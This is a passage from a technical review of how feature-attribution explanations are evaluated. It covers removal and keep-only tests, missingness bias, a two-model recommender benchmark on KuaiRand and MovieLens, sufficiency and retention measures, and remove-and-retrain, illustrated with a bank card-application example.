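A blank avoids these side effects, but it is still an input. It receives some of the attention weight unless the engineer also masks it out of the attention step, and in a model that adds position vectors, its slot still contains one. How unusual the blank is depends on the model's training. SASRec is trained with padding only at the left end of short histories, so a blank between visits 3 and 5 is unlike its training data. BERT4Rec, another common recommender, is trained to fill in items hidden behind a mask token, so its training histories often have such tokens in the middle.

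Events from the data look the most natural, and there are two ways to choose them. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, write the model's output on the kept inputs S as one of these averages:

- E[f(x_S, X_S̄)], where the replacements X_S̄ come from the data at large, whatever the kept inputs are;
- E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], where the replacements have to fit the kept inputs.

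Under the first rule, Ana might get a mortgage payment although she has no mortgage. Under the second, a likely replacement for visit 4 is another visit to the comparison page, because customers who open it once often open it again. The replacement would restore much of what the test was meant to remove. The second rule therefore suits an explanation meant to be true to the data rather than to the model.

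Covert and colleagues also state that removal is complete only if the output is the same for any two inputs that agree on everything kept. Blurring part of a photograph fails this condition because large shapes remain visible. Deleting visit 4 while leaving the nine in visit 5 also fails it.

### Reactions to unfamiliar inputs

If the score falls after a removal, the model may have lost information the prediction depended on. Its output may also be more or less arbitrary because the altered history is unlike anything in its training data.

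In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that, for one fixed model, the output clearly changed because someone replaced part of the input, contrary to how the problem is usually described. They worry instead about how people interpret the result, because people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data. Suppose a language model is trained to judge the sentiment of single words, and a word's importance is measured by replacing it with a mask token. The training data never contained that token, so the model's output for it, which is used in every importance score, depends mostly on the network's random starting values and its training settings.

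They tested five kinds of removal on two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, with ten training runs of each per task. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and treated the loss of accuracy as a sign of how unfamiliar the altered text was. Using mask tokens or blocking attention to the removed words reduced accuracy the least. Zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than mask tokens did, and deleting words lowered it by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention to them. Averaging over plausible substitute words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option.

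That last result is surprising if plausible substitutes are supposed to keep the input familiar, but accuracy is an imperfect proxy for familiarity. A substitute word can turn a positive review into a negative one, and a correct prediction for the new text may then count as an error against the original label.

Hase and colleagues address this by training the model on altered inputs from the start. Each training batch contains every text twice, once complete and once with only 5% to 50% of its words. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average, made the models up to 22.9 points more robust to removals, and nearly erased the differences between the kinds of removal. It also lowered scores on the removal tests. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the best removals found by random search reduced the ordinary model's confidence by 55.78 points and the retrained model's by only 31.62.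 Hase and colleagues' explanation is that removals that push confidence to an extreme are easier to find when the input is unfamiliar. A large drop on an ordinary model is therefore weaker evidence for a ranking than it appears.

### Missingness bias

The distortion can push predictions in a consistent direction. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of photographs and watched the predictions of a convolutional network, which slides small filters over neighbouring parts of the input. Whichever patches were missing, the predictions drifted towards a few classes, such as crossword puzzle, maze and carton. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias.

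Blacking out parts of an input can make a removal test useless. One study ranked the patches of each image in four ways: by an explanation of the network being tested, by an explanation of the same network trained from a different random start, by an explanation of a network with a different design, and at random. Blacking out the top patches changed the convolutional network's predictions at roughly the same rate for all four rankings. The study then repeated the test on a transformer, leaving out the top patches entirely while the remaining patches kept their position codes. The ranking from the model's own explanation had the largest effect, followed by the ranking from the same model trained from a different random start. The other two had little effect.

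Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give a medical example. Their classifier finds a tumour in a brain scan, but when they black out irrelevant regions it switches to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. They measure the bias as

D_KL(class frequencies on altered inputs ‖ class frequencies on complete inputs)

which is 0 if the model predicts each class as often as before. To reduce it, they leave the model frozen and pass its raw outputs z through a correction Wz + b, which they fit so that the prediction on an altered input matches the one on the complete input. This often worked as well as retraining, or better. Built-in support for missing values was no guarantee: on two tabular datasets, using it in XGBoost, a tree-based model, made the bias worse. The correction does change the function under test, so a removal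 test on the corrected outputs checks an explanation of the corrected model.

The measure can mislead when outcomes are rare, as with card applications. Suppose a bank's model gives 4% of customers a better-than-even chance of applying, and this falls to 1% after the bank removes events at random. The divergence is 0.017, but this doesn't necessarily indicate bias, because even a perfect model would be confident about fewer customers when it had less information. If the removals are random, a perfect model's average probability over all customers should stay the same, so comparing that average before and after removal is a fairer check for this kind of prediction.

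### How the replacement affects which method wins

Even in a linear model, the choice of replacement can determine which attribution method scores best. Let the output be 2x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5. Replacing an input with zero lowers the output by 2 for x₁ and by 5 for x₂, so a good ranking puts x₂ first, as Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline does. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 instead changes the output by an average of 1 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, so a good ranking now puts x₁ first, as the plain gradient does. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves the general version of this for linear models. It also tests more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier, where the ranking of the methods changed a lot with the replacement. None of the standard replacements both removed the information and kept the image familiar to the classifier.

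Covert and colleagues show that a test can favour methods that remove inputs the same way it does. They explained a digit classifier with Shapley values, once by setting missing pixels to zero and once with a surrogate, a second model trained to imitate the classifier when pixels are missing. They then removed the highest-ranked pixels from 100 digits and measured the damage, with a higher score indicating a better explanation. The zero-based explanation scored 10.286 against the surrogate-based explanation's 4.443 when the test also used zeros, but only 0.466 against 3.151 when the test used the surrogate.

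A replacement can also make a history look typical of one outcome. A bank customer with many blank events may look inactive, and inactive customers seldom apply for cards. Blanking events would then lower the score of someone like Ana for reasons unrelated to the ranking, and would barely change the score of a customer whom the model already expects not to apply. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, found such differences between classes in four time-series datasets, often largest for the replacements that seemed most effective overall. They point out that a perfect result for one class and a useless one for the other average to 0.5, which looks moderately good. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) used artificial series in which the informative segment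 was known. The attributions frequently scored better for one class in removal tests but better for the other when compared with the known segment.

A partial safeguard is to compare one set of removals with another that uses the same replacement. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) compares zeroing the top features with zeroing random ones. Baer and colleagues compare removing the most relevant points first with removing the least relevant first. Both comparisons cancel any harm that blanks cause wherever they occur, but not harm that depends on which events are blank.

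### A benchmark with two models

Pandey and colleagues tried to avoid unfamiliar inputs in their Capital One benchmark of September 2026 by training two models of the same design. They trained Model A on complete histories and used it to produce the attribution scores. They trained Model B on histories in which each event had a 5% chance of being replaced with zeros, and used it as the probe to measure the effect of removing events. This takes less computation than retraining a model for every ranking.

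The test sorts a history's events by their scores from model A and divides them into groups of 5%, which makes 20 groups of five events for a history of 100. It blanks one group at a time and records the probability that model B gives to the target outcome. With φ̄_g as the mean score in group g, y_g as the mean probability over all test histories when group g is blank, and φ̄ and ȳ as the averages over the groups, the result is the Pearson correlation

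c_f = Σ_g (φ̄_g − φ̄)(y_g − ȳ) / √[ Σ_g (φ̄_g − φ̄)² · Σ_g (y_g − ȳ)² ]

A c_f of −1 means that the probability after removal falls linearly as the group's score rises, so removing the top-scoring group leaves the probability lowest. A value of 0 means there is no linear relation. A value of +1 means the ranking is reversed, so removing the top-ranked events leaves the probability highest.

There were two datasets. KuaiRand-1k comes from a short-video platform, and the task is to predict whether a user will watch the latest video for at least 18 seconds, from a history of 100 or 1,000 events. MovieLens-1M contains film ratings, and the task is to predict the next film from a history of 200. These are the mean scores:

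| Model | Method | KuaiRand, 100 events | KuaiRand, 1,000 events | MovieLens, 200 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random ranking | −0.071 | +0.064 | −0.012 |
| CNN | Integrated Gradients | −0.972 | −0.908 | −0.952 |
| CNN | GradientSHAP | −0.986 | −0.940 | −0.792 |
| CNN | DeepLIFT | −0.976 | −0.934 | −0.799 |
| CNN | KernelSHAP | −0.978 | −0.823 | −0.867 |
| CNN | LIME | −0.582 | −0.224 | −0.897 |
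| CNN | Grad-CAM | +0.067 | +0.458 | +0.021 |
| Plain Transformer | Attention tracing | +0.930 | +0.178 | −0.951 |
| Plain Transformer | Grad-SAM | −0.825 | −0.308 | −0.986 |
| SASRec | Attention tracing | +0.375 | +0.142 | −0.032 |
| SASRec | Grad-SAM | −0.948 | −0.983 | −0.904 |
| BERT4Rec | Attention tracing | −0.746 | −0.529 | −0.944 |
| BERT4Rec | Grad-SAM | −0.881 | −0.923 | −0.961 |
| TimeSliver | Its own scores | −0.961 | −0.888 | −0.841 |

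The CNN is a convolutional neural network. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a blank input and passes the differences back to the events. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered histories. Grad-CAM combines activations and gradients from the last convolutional layer. TimeSliver is a small predictive model that computes event scores as part of its prediction. The tenth method, DeepLIFT-SHAP, matched DeepLIFT to the last printed digit, which is unsurprising because it averages over several reference inputs and Pandey and colleagues set all of them close to zero.

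Integrated Gradients is the most consistent method on the CNN, with c_f below −0.9 in all three columns. It was also robust when Pandey and colleagues blanked up to 25% of the events at random and recomputed the scores. On MovieLens, its scores peaked sharply at the most recent events, so keeping a user's latest events is a reasonable substitute for keeping the most influential ones. This is not the case on KuaiRand, where the scores did not favour recent events.

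Grad-SAM's score on the plain Transformer worsened from −0.825 at 100 events to −0.308 at 1,000. Pandey and colleagues attribute the decline to softmax, which spreads attention more evenly as histories get longer, so that the weights no longer distinguish particular events. Their figures fit this explanation only loosely. The score was −0.946 at 300 events, the best of all the lengths they tried, then −0.368 at 500 and −0.666 at 750. SASRec and BERT4Rec also use softmax attention, yet Grad-SAM did slightly better on both at 1,000 events than at 100. Length may be part of the cause, but something about the plain Transformer must matter too.

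### The dispute over attention

Researchers already disagreed in 2019 about whether attention weights explain a prediction, and three papers that year tested the idea on language tasks. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace studied recurrent networks with an attention layer and found that the weights often correlated only weakly with gradients and leave-one-out scores. They also shuffled the weights and searched for very different weights that would leave the output almost unchanged, which they often found. They argued that if two contradictory sets of weights produce the same prediction, neither can be presented as the reason for it.

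In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith came closer to a removal test by setting the highest attention weights in trained text classifiers to zero, rescaling the rest and checking whether the decision changed. Words with more attention tended to affect the decision more, but the relation was noisy. Ranking the weights by their gradients often predicted the effect of removing them better than ranking them by size did.

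In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied mainly to Jain and Wallace. They argued that attention weights can't be swapped freely, because the network computes them with parameters it learned together with everything else. A trained network might never produce weights that were invented for one prediction at a time. So they trained entire networks to give the same predictions with different attention. When they used the weights in a simpler model, the original weights were more useful than the alternatives. On some datasets, uniform weights did about as well as learned ones, so attention could explain little there. In their view, an explanation can be plausible without being the only one possible, so whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what a person wants from one.

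The benchmark extends Serrano and Smith's result to user histories. Grad-SAM, which multiplies attention by its gradient, beat attention tracing in all nine comparisons. The benchmark also gives some support to Wiegreffe and Pinter's view that each case needs checking. On the plain Transformer, attention tracing scored −0.951 for films and +0.930 for short videos, so a good result on one task doesn't guarantee a good result for the same design on another. Pandey and colleagues didn't look for alternative attention weights, so the benchmark doesn't test Jain and Wallace's argument about them.

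The +0.930 means that attention tracing ranks events the wrong way round as a guide to which ones support the outcome, but the benchmark can't show whether the heavily attended events had little effect on the prediction or a strong effect in the other direction. If a model attends heavily to a visit to the account-closing page, and that visit lowers the chance of a card application, removing it raises the probability and pushes c_f towards +1, even though the attention found an influential event. The gradient-based scores in the benchmark are also unsigned, so they have the same problem, although their strongly negative results suggest that it was not severe on these datasets.

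### How far the benchmark's scores can be trusted

The probe is a different model from the one being explained, so it may not reflect what the original model relies on. Hase and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier method that used a separate evaluation model. In a related point, Covert and colleagues argue that testing with a model trained on missing inputs measures how much information the selected inputs contain. Suppose that the explained model relies on Ana's visit 3 and the probe relies on visit 4, because the two visits are interchangeable. A correct explanation would then get a poor c_f. The experiment with the transformer's twin suggests that models of the same design overlap considerably, but not completely, in what they rely on.

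Model B's training also resembles the test less than the matching 5% suggests, because training blanks events at random, while the test blanks the top-ranked ones. The chance that random blanking hits all five top-ranked events in a history is 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million. With 427,574 training histories, that happens to a single history once in every seven or eight passes through the data, on average.

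Averaging hides how well a method does for any one user. Suppose that scores and effects correlate at only −0.1 within each history, and that every history shares the same weak pattern, with the rest being noise. Averaging over 10,000 independent histories nearly cancels the noise, so the averages correlate at about −0.995. A c_f of −0.972 therefore shows that Integrated Gradients gets the order right on average, but not whether it ranks Ana's six visits accurately.

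c_f also doesn't measure how much the events matter. Suppose the probability is 0.610 without the top group, 0.611 without the second and 0.612 without the third. If the groups' scores are evenly spaced, c_f is −1, the same as it would be for 0.50, 0.56 and 0.62. A method can therefore get a near-perfect c_f on a model for which no small group of events makes much difference, so the benchmark can't establish that a few events are enough to reproduce the prediction.

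The gradient and perturbation methods may have an advantage, because most of them measure influence against the same zeros that the test uses to replace removed events. Covert and colleagues' digit experiment shows how large such an advantage can be. But it can't explain all the results in the table, since LIME uses zeros and did poorly on long histories, while Grad-SAM has no baseline and did very well on SASRec.

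To save computing time, Pandey and colleagues cut KuaiRand from 1,000 users to 100. They justify this by showing that the models' AUROC is similar to published values, which supports the predictions more than the attributions. The 100 users supply 610,880 histories across training, validation and testing, or about 6,100 each. With 100 events per history, these must overlap heavily, or each user would have had to watch about 610,000 videos. The effective sample is therefore much smaller than the number of histories. The paper also reports KuaiRand scores for SASRec and BERT4Rec, which conflicts with an appendix that describes both as trained only on MovieLens.

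The mismatch between the two models would be the easiest of these problems to fix. Pandey and colleagues could use model B, which already handles blanks, for both the attribution scores and the removals. This would follow Hase and colleagues' approach. A bank would then have to deploy model B if it wanted its explanations to describe the model in use.

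## Scoring only the top events with the original model

A removal test shows whether a prediction suffers without its top-ranked events, but not whether those events would have been enough on their own. To test that, an analyst can keep only the top-ranked events and run the same model again. This keep-only test with frozen scoring needs no training.

### The keep-only test

For a prediction f(x) from a history x of L events, the test has three steps:

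1. Score every event with an attribution method.
2. Select the K events with the highest scores and put them back in order of time. Call this set S_K.
3. Run the frozen model on S_K alone and compare the result with f(x).

The difference between the two scores is the sufficiency gap:

gap(K) = f(x) − f(S_K)

In the A-B-C example, where the full score is 0.8, keeping only A leaves a gap of 0.2, and so does keeping A and B. Keeping A and C leaves no gap. If the history also contains E, the visit to the account-closing page, keeping only A and C overshoots the full score and leaves a gap of −0.3.

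Researchers treat such overshoot inconsistently. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) evaluates explanations of text classifiers by averaging the gap over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, and treats lower values as better. On one set of reading questions, the words that LIME ranked highest had an average gap of −0.079, so the model was on average more confident with those words than with the whole text. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) sets negative gaps to zero, so a selection that overshoots is rated the same as one that matches the full-text prediction exactly. If the aim is to reproduce the prediction, both conventions are wrong, and the analyst should use the absolute value of the gap.

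A large gap can also arise because the shortened input is unfamiliar to the model, as in removal tests. When Sridhar and colleagues corrected a brain-scan classifier for missingness bias, the explanations they tested got better sufficiency scores.

### The retention curve

Repeating the test for different values of K gives a retention curve, which plots performance against the number of events kept. The horizontal axis should show the number of events rather than a percentage. Varasteh, McKinnie and Burke (2026), in *Counterfactual Profile Perturbations for Recommendation Explanations*, point out that the use of percentages comes from image research, where pictures usually have the same number of pixels. User histories vary widely in length, so keeping 10% can mean two events for one user and 100 for another.

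To summarise a curve in one number, an analyst can divide the performance at each length, m(K), by the performance on full histories, m(L), and take the average height:

Area = 1/(L − 1) · ∫₁ᴸ m(K)/m(L) dK

Papers often call both this area and AUROC "AUC", but the two are unrelated. This area can be greater than 1. Suppose each history has five events, and a model reaches 0.9 of its full performance with one event, 1.2 with three and 1 with all five. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 1.075.

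Performance can rise above its full-history level because m compares the model's output with what the user did next, and some events make the model's predictions worse, such as the video about pork ribs in the history of the user who wanted a vegetarian dinner. If the curve plotted agreement with the full-history model, it could never exceed 1, since agreement is perfect when the model receives every event.

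A short history can beat the full one even when the area is below 1. For example, if the scores are 0.2 with one event, 1.1 with three and 1 with all five, the area is 0.85. The area also depends very little on short histories. For a history of 1,000 events, lengths from 100 to 1,000 make up 90% of the range, and lengths up to 12 make up about 1%. A method can therefore get an excellent area without showing that a few events are enough.

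### The history-shortening study

After their benchmark, Pandey and colleagues ran a keep-only test on four recommender designs. They wanted to know whether a company could select the important events in advance, store only those, and use its existing model to make predictions from them with less computation.

The team tested SASRec, BERT4Rec, Mamba and LONGER, a recommender built for long histories. The histories came from MovieLens-1M (200 events), MovieLens-10M (500 events) and KuaiRand-1K (500 and 1,000 events). Each model predicted the next film or video. The team trained each model with three random seeds and tested 11 to 17 values of K. They ranked events by each event's score for the model's own top recommendation, so the selection depends on the prediction it is meant to reproduce.

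They compared the attribution methods with two baselines that don't use the model: K random events and the K most recent events. The table shows the normalised area for NDCG@10, with standard deviations over the three seeds.

| Model | Events kept | MovieLens-1M | MovieLens-10M | KuaiRand-1K | KuaiRand-1K, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Random | 0.68 ± 0.01 | 0.72 ± 0.04 | 0.90 ± 0.10 | 0.88 ± 0.12 |
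| SASRec | Most recent | 0.97 ± 0.03 | 1.00 ± 0.02 | 0.94 ± 0.03 | 0.99 ± 0.06 |
| SASRec | Integrated Gradients | 0.96 ± 0.04 | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 1.18 ± 0.06 | 1.10 ± 0.18 |
| BERT4Rec | Random | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 1.10 ± 0.07 | 1.15 ± 0.15 |
| BERT4Rec | Most recent | 0.87 ± 0.07 | 0.88 ± 0.05 | 1.06 ± 0.10 | 1.14 ± 0.16 |
| BERT4Rec | Integrated Gradients | 0.85 ± 0.07 | 0.90 ± 0.02 | 1.36 ± 0.41 | 1.49 ± 0.48 |
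| Mamba | Random | 0.64 ± 0.01 | 0.67 ± 0.03 | 0.87 ± 0.13 | 0.89 ± 0.10 |
| Mamba | Most recent | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 0.96 ± 0.12 | 0.94 ± 0.12 |
| Mamba | Integrated Gradients | 0.95 ± 0.01 | 0.99 ± 0.02 | 1.27 ± 0.16 | 1.01 ± 0.12 |
| LONGER | Random | 0.58 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.06 | 0.80 ± 0.11 | 0.77 ± 0.08 |
| LONGER | Most recent | 0.85 ± 0.03 | 0.78 ± 0.04 | 0.83 ± 0.22 | 0.84 ± 0.10 |
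| LONGER | Integrated Gradients | 0.77 ± 0.06 | 0.80 ± 0.05 | 1.03 ± 0.12 | 1.09 ± 0.12 |

Averaged over all 16 combinations, Integrated Gradients beat recency by about 11%, GradientSHAP by 9.1% and Grad-SAM by 4.5%. Attention tracing trailed recency by 11.8%. Grad-SAM and attention tracing need attention weights, so the team ran them only on SASRec and BERT4Rec.

The 11% average combines a large gain on one platform with almost none on the other. On KuaiRand-1K, Integrated Gradients beat recency by 27.6%. On MovieLens-10M the difference was 0.2%, and on MovieLens-1M recency did better. This fits the September benchmark, where Pandey and colleagues found influence concentrated in the latest events on MovieLens but not on KuaiRand.

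### How large the gains are

The study's comparison at fixed lengths of 6, 12, 25, 50 and 100 events is more informative about short histories than the areas are. Integrated Gradients had the best average rank of the six selection methods, 2.00, compared with 3.11 for recency and 5.52 for random selection. On MovieLens-1M, recency again came first. Pandey and colleagues describe these ranks as covering all four designs, but the six average ranks on each dataset add up to 21, which is possible only if every comparison included all six methods. The ranks can therefore come only from SASRec and BERT4Rec. They also don't show how much performance six events retain, only the order of the methods.

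The absolute scores on KuaiRand are very low. For SASRec on the 500-event histories, the best short histories had a test NDCG@10 of 0.0037 when Integrated Gradients selected the events and 0.0022 when recency did. The team chose the lengths of these short histories on validation data. Across the 6,553 test histories, the difference in scores is equivalent to moving the right video from outside the top ten to first place in about ten histories.

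Low scores are expected with a catalogue of 1.1 million videos. Random ranking would score only about 0.000004, so the model has learned something, but the measurement is coarse. The KuaiRand models also represent each video only by its type and tags. Videos that share these get the same score, so their relative order depends on the sorting procedure.

The results also vary widely. Grad-SAM's area for BERT4Rec on KuaiRand-1K was 1.83, with a standard deviation of 0.74. Dividing by the full-history score can add to this variation. If that score is a quarter too low by chance, every point on the curve rises by a third. The division affects all methods equally within a seed, so comparing methods is safer than claiming that one of them beats the full history. Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP both beat recency in all eight KuaiRand comparisons, which is hard to attribute to luck alone, although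 the comparisons are not independent because the two KuaiRand datasets share many users.

The percentages and the absolute scores also come from different data. The areas come from the validation split, and the team sped up its validation sweeps by ranking the right item against 100 sampled items. On the test split, it ranked the right item against the whole catalogue, which is much harder.

The evidence that predictions from short histories take less computation is better. With SASRec on KuaiRand-1K, a prediction from the best short history took about 0.30 billion arithmetic operations when events were selected by Integrated Gradients and 0.57 billion when they were selected by recency. Scoring the catalogue accounts for roughly 0.28 billion of each total, so processing the history took about 0.02 billion operations with Integrated Gradients and 0.29 billion with recency. Integrated Gradients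 evidently needed far fewer events to reach its best result. However, computing its scores took 38.75 billion operations per history, so a company saves computation only if it uses each shortened history for many predictions.

### Why the baselines are indispensable

For BERT4Rec on KuaiRand, even random selection had an area above 1, with 1.10 on the 500-event histories and 1.15 on the longer ones. Random selection ignores which events matter, so this gain comes from shortening the history itself. Integrated Gradients reached 1.36 and 1.49, so between a quarter and a third of its apparent gain over the full history was available without any attribution. BERT4Rec may handle long KuaiRand histories badly, but the study does not establish the cause. Random selection stayed below 1 with the other three designs.

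A random baseline can also show that a small sufficiency gap is unimpressive. DeYoung and colleagues found an average gap of 0.122 for attention weights on a fact-checking task, exactly the same as for random words. Attention did worse than random words on a task about whether one sentence follows from another (0.583 against 0.487), but much better on film reviews (0.097 against 0.330).

Running the model with no events is also useful. Suppose a bank's model gives a customer a 2.0% chance of applying for a card from the full history, and 1.8% from the static context alone. Any two visits might then give a prediction within 0.2 percentage points of the full-history one, so a small gap would be weak evidence that those visits were well chosen.

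The recency baseline addresses the more practical question of whether attribution improves on the rule engineers would use anyway. The K most recent events also form an unbroken stretch of history, like a newer user's, whereas the top-ranked events may lie months apart. If recency does as well as attribution, the model may need only the latest events, and the ranking adds nothing. A stricter baseline would draw random events with the same distribution of ages as the top-ranked ones. Beating it would show that the ranking contains information beyond how recent each event is.

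A simple rule can explain recommendations better than a trained attribution model. Varasteh and colleagues re-examined LXR, a neural network trained to find which items in a user's profile account for a recommendation. They compared it with a rule that ranks the user's items by their similarity to the recommended item, using the recommender's own embeddings. When the recommender was a matrix factorization model, which scores an item by multiplying a user vector with an item vector, the rule beat LXR on all three datasets at explaining items drawn from the top ten. This was a removal test, but keep-only tests also need strong baselines, because weak ones make any attribution method look good.

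Pandey and colleagues also replaced 10%, 30% or 50% of the events in test histories with random items. Integrated Gradients then beat recency by 37% on average. When they instead corrupted the most recent events, recency did worse than random selection on KuaiRand, which was nearly inevitable because recency keeps exactly those events.

### Accuracy and reproduction

The two quality measures in the history-shortening study, NDCG@10 and hit rate, compare the model's output with the user's next choice, so they measure accuracy rather than reproduction. The model reproduces a prediction if it gives the same output for a user as it did with the full history, whether or not that output is right.

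Equal accuracy does not show that shortened histories reproduce a model's full-history predictions. Suppose a model predicts whether each of 1,000 customers will apply for a card, and gets 900 right from their full histories. If it also gets 900 right from shortened histories, its predictions may be identical, or they may differ for as many as 200 customers, with 100 changing from right to wrong and 100 from wrong to right. If it gets 920 right from the shortened histories, at least 20 predictions must have changed, so the shortened histories have not reproduced the full-history predictions.

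The experiment with corrupted histories illustrates the same point. Shortening the histories improved the recommendations by leaving out events that had misled the model. This is a success for an engineer, but it removes part of the explanation for the model's original recommendation. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, similarly object to judging explanations by accuracy, which they say shifts the focus from the model to the data. If a model has learned a spurious pattern, removing the inputs it relies on can improve its performance.

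On KuaiRand, accuracy barely measures whether the top events reproduce the full-history prediction. A right answer in tenth place contributes 0.29 to NDCG@10, so an average of 0.0037 means that at most 1.3% of test histories had the right video in the top ten. The rest contributed zero, so their recommendation lists could have been completely different from the full-history lists without changing the score.

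A compressed language model can be nearly as accurate as the original and still give many different answers. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, tested six ways of storing a model's numbers with less precision. Accuracy on seven tasks changed by no more than about 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. When they compressed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 4 bits, 5.0% of its correct answers on a multiple-choice exam changed, as did 13.2% of its incorrect ones. Incorrect answers usually had a smaller lead over the alternatives, so a small disturbance changed them more often. Some of the new answers were right, which nearly offset the correct answers that were lost.

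Dutta and colleagues distinguish capability metrics, such as accuracy, from distance metrics, which compare the new model with the original. A keep-only test of whether a few events reproduce a prediction needs a distance metric. Pandey and colleagues could compute one from their existing runs, for example by checking where the full-history model's top recommendation ranks after the history is shortened.

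### Measuring reproduction for each user

The most direct measure is the score difference |f(x) − f(S_K)| for each user. Taking the absolute value before averaging prevents a rise of 0.3 for one user from cancelling a fall of 0.3 for another. The average can still hide a few large failures, so it helps to report the share of users whose difference stays below a chosen limit, such as 0.02.

Some studies use a ratio instead. Barkan, Schein and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration*, divided the score on the kept items by the score on the full profile. They tested frozen recommenders that treat a profile as an unordered set of items, so the results do not transfer directly to sequence models. These are the average ratios on MovieLens-1M for SPINRec, their own attribution method:

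| Recommender | 2 items kept | 3 items kept | 4 items kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Variational autoencoder | 3.63 | 4.20 | 4.52 |

For matrix factorization, four films recover most of the score. For the autoencoder, which compresses a profile and reconstructs it, two films produce more than three times the full-profile score. Barkan and colleagues count higher ratios as better, so by their standard this is the best result in the table, even though it is the furthest from the full-profile score. Of the ten methods they compared, the one whose average ratio for two films was closest to 1, at 0.998, ranked second to last. An average near 1 could still result from large overshoots and shortfalls that cancel out, which is another reason to look at individual users.

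A score difference of zero can result from cancellation. Suppose one discarded event raises the score by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3. The kept events give the same score as the full history, even though the model used both discarded events. Jang and colleagues propose a measure that detects this by removing the lowest-ranked inputs one at a time and adding up the size of each change in the prediction, so opposite changes do not cancel. This is a stricter requirement than sufficiency because the measure tests whether the discarded events had any effect, as well as whether the remaining ones give the right total.

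Often the order of the scores matters more than their values. If a bank sends card offers to the customers with the highest scores, it can compute the Spearman correlation between full-history and short-history scores across customers. The correlation stays at 1 even if every score falls by half. Recommenders produce a ranked list for each user, and an error at the top matters more than one in 500th place. Rank-biased overlap suits this case because it measures the share of items that two lists have in common at each depth and gives the most weight to the top. Varasteh and colleagues use it to compare explanations, and it works equally well for comparing recommendations before and after the history is shortened.

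The third measure is the share of decisions changed. For a recommender, this could be the share of users whose top item changes, and for the bank, the share of offers that go to different customers. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, examined whether a distance between probability distributions can predict this share. Across 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 language models, the share of changed next-word choices was close to the total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability), with a median ratio of 1.05 between the two. Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is reported more often, predicted the share poorly across models and texts, because the number of changed choices at a given divergence varied fourfold.

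That near one-to-one relation may not hold for a bank. Suppose a customer's probability of applying falls from 4% to 2%, a total variation of 0.02. If the bank makes offers only above 50%, its decision stays the same, but it might change if the bank makes offers to the top 5% of customers. The bank has to run the model on both versions of each history anyway, so it can count the decisions that change under the rule it uses.

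## Retraining a model on the top events alone

A frozen model may predict badly from a shortened history because the discarded events mattered, or because its training data contained few histories that short. To remove this ambiguity, the analyst shortens every customer's history in both the training and test data, trains a new model on the short histories, and compares it with the full-history model.

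The new model is trained on short histories, but it also has new parameters, so it may use the events differently from the original. Suppose the bank's full-history model relies on Ana's first visit to the comparison page (visit 3) and ignores her second (visit 4), because customers in the training data nearly always made both. Given visit 4 alone, the original model predicts poorly. A new model trained on histories that contain only the second visit can learn that it also precedes applications, and may predict as well as the original did from the full history. That result would show that visit 4 carries the information needed for the prediction, but not that the original model used it.

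Let f_θ be the full-history model and S_K(x) the top K events of history x. Frozen scoring compares f_θ(x) with f_θ(S_K(x)). Retraining compares f_θ(x) with f_θ′(S_K(x)), where θ′ are parameters fitted to the short histories. With enough data and a flexible network, f_θ′(S_K(x)) approaches P(Y | S_K(x)), the best possible prediction from the kept events. θ affects this limit only through the choice of events.

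A retrained model can be much more accurate than a frozen one on the same short histories. It should rarely be much less accurate, because training could in principle have reached the frozen model's parameters.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates*, developed a retraining test for image classifiers and called it ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It has five steps:

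1. Train a network on complete photographs.
2. Rank the pixels of every training and test photograph with an attribution method.
3. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with an average colour.
4. Train a new network from random starting values on the altered photographs, and measure its accuracy on altered test photographs.
5. Do the same for other rankings, including a random one. The ranking whose removals reduce accuracy the most is the best.

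The test takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets from three image collections and reported accuracies averaged over five training runs.

Their results show that testing a frozen model can exaggerate how much information is lost when inputs are removed. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, the network classified 76.7% of complete test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, the frozen network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, while a retrained network reached 63.5%. More than four fifths of the frozen network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliar input rather than missing information.

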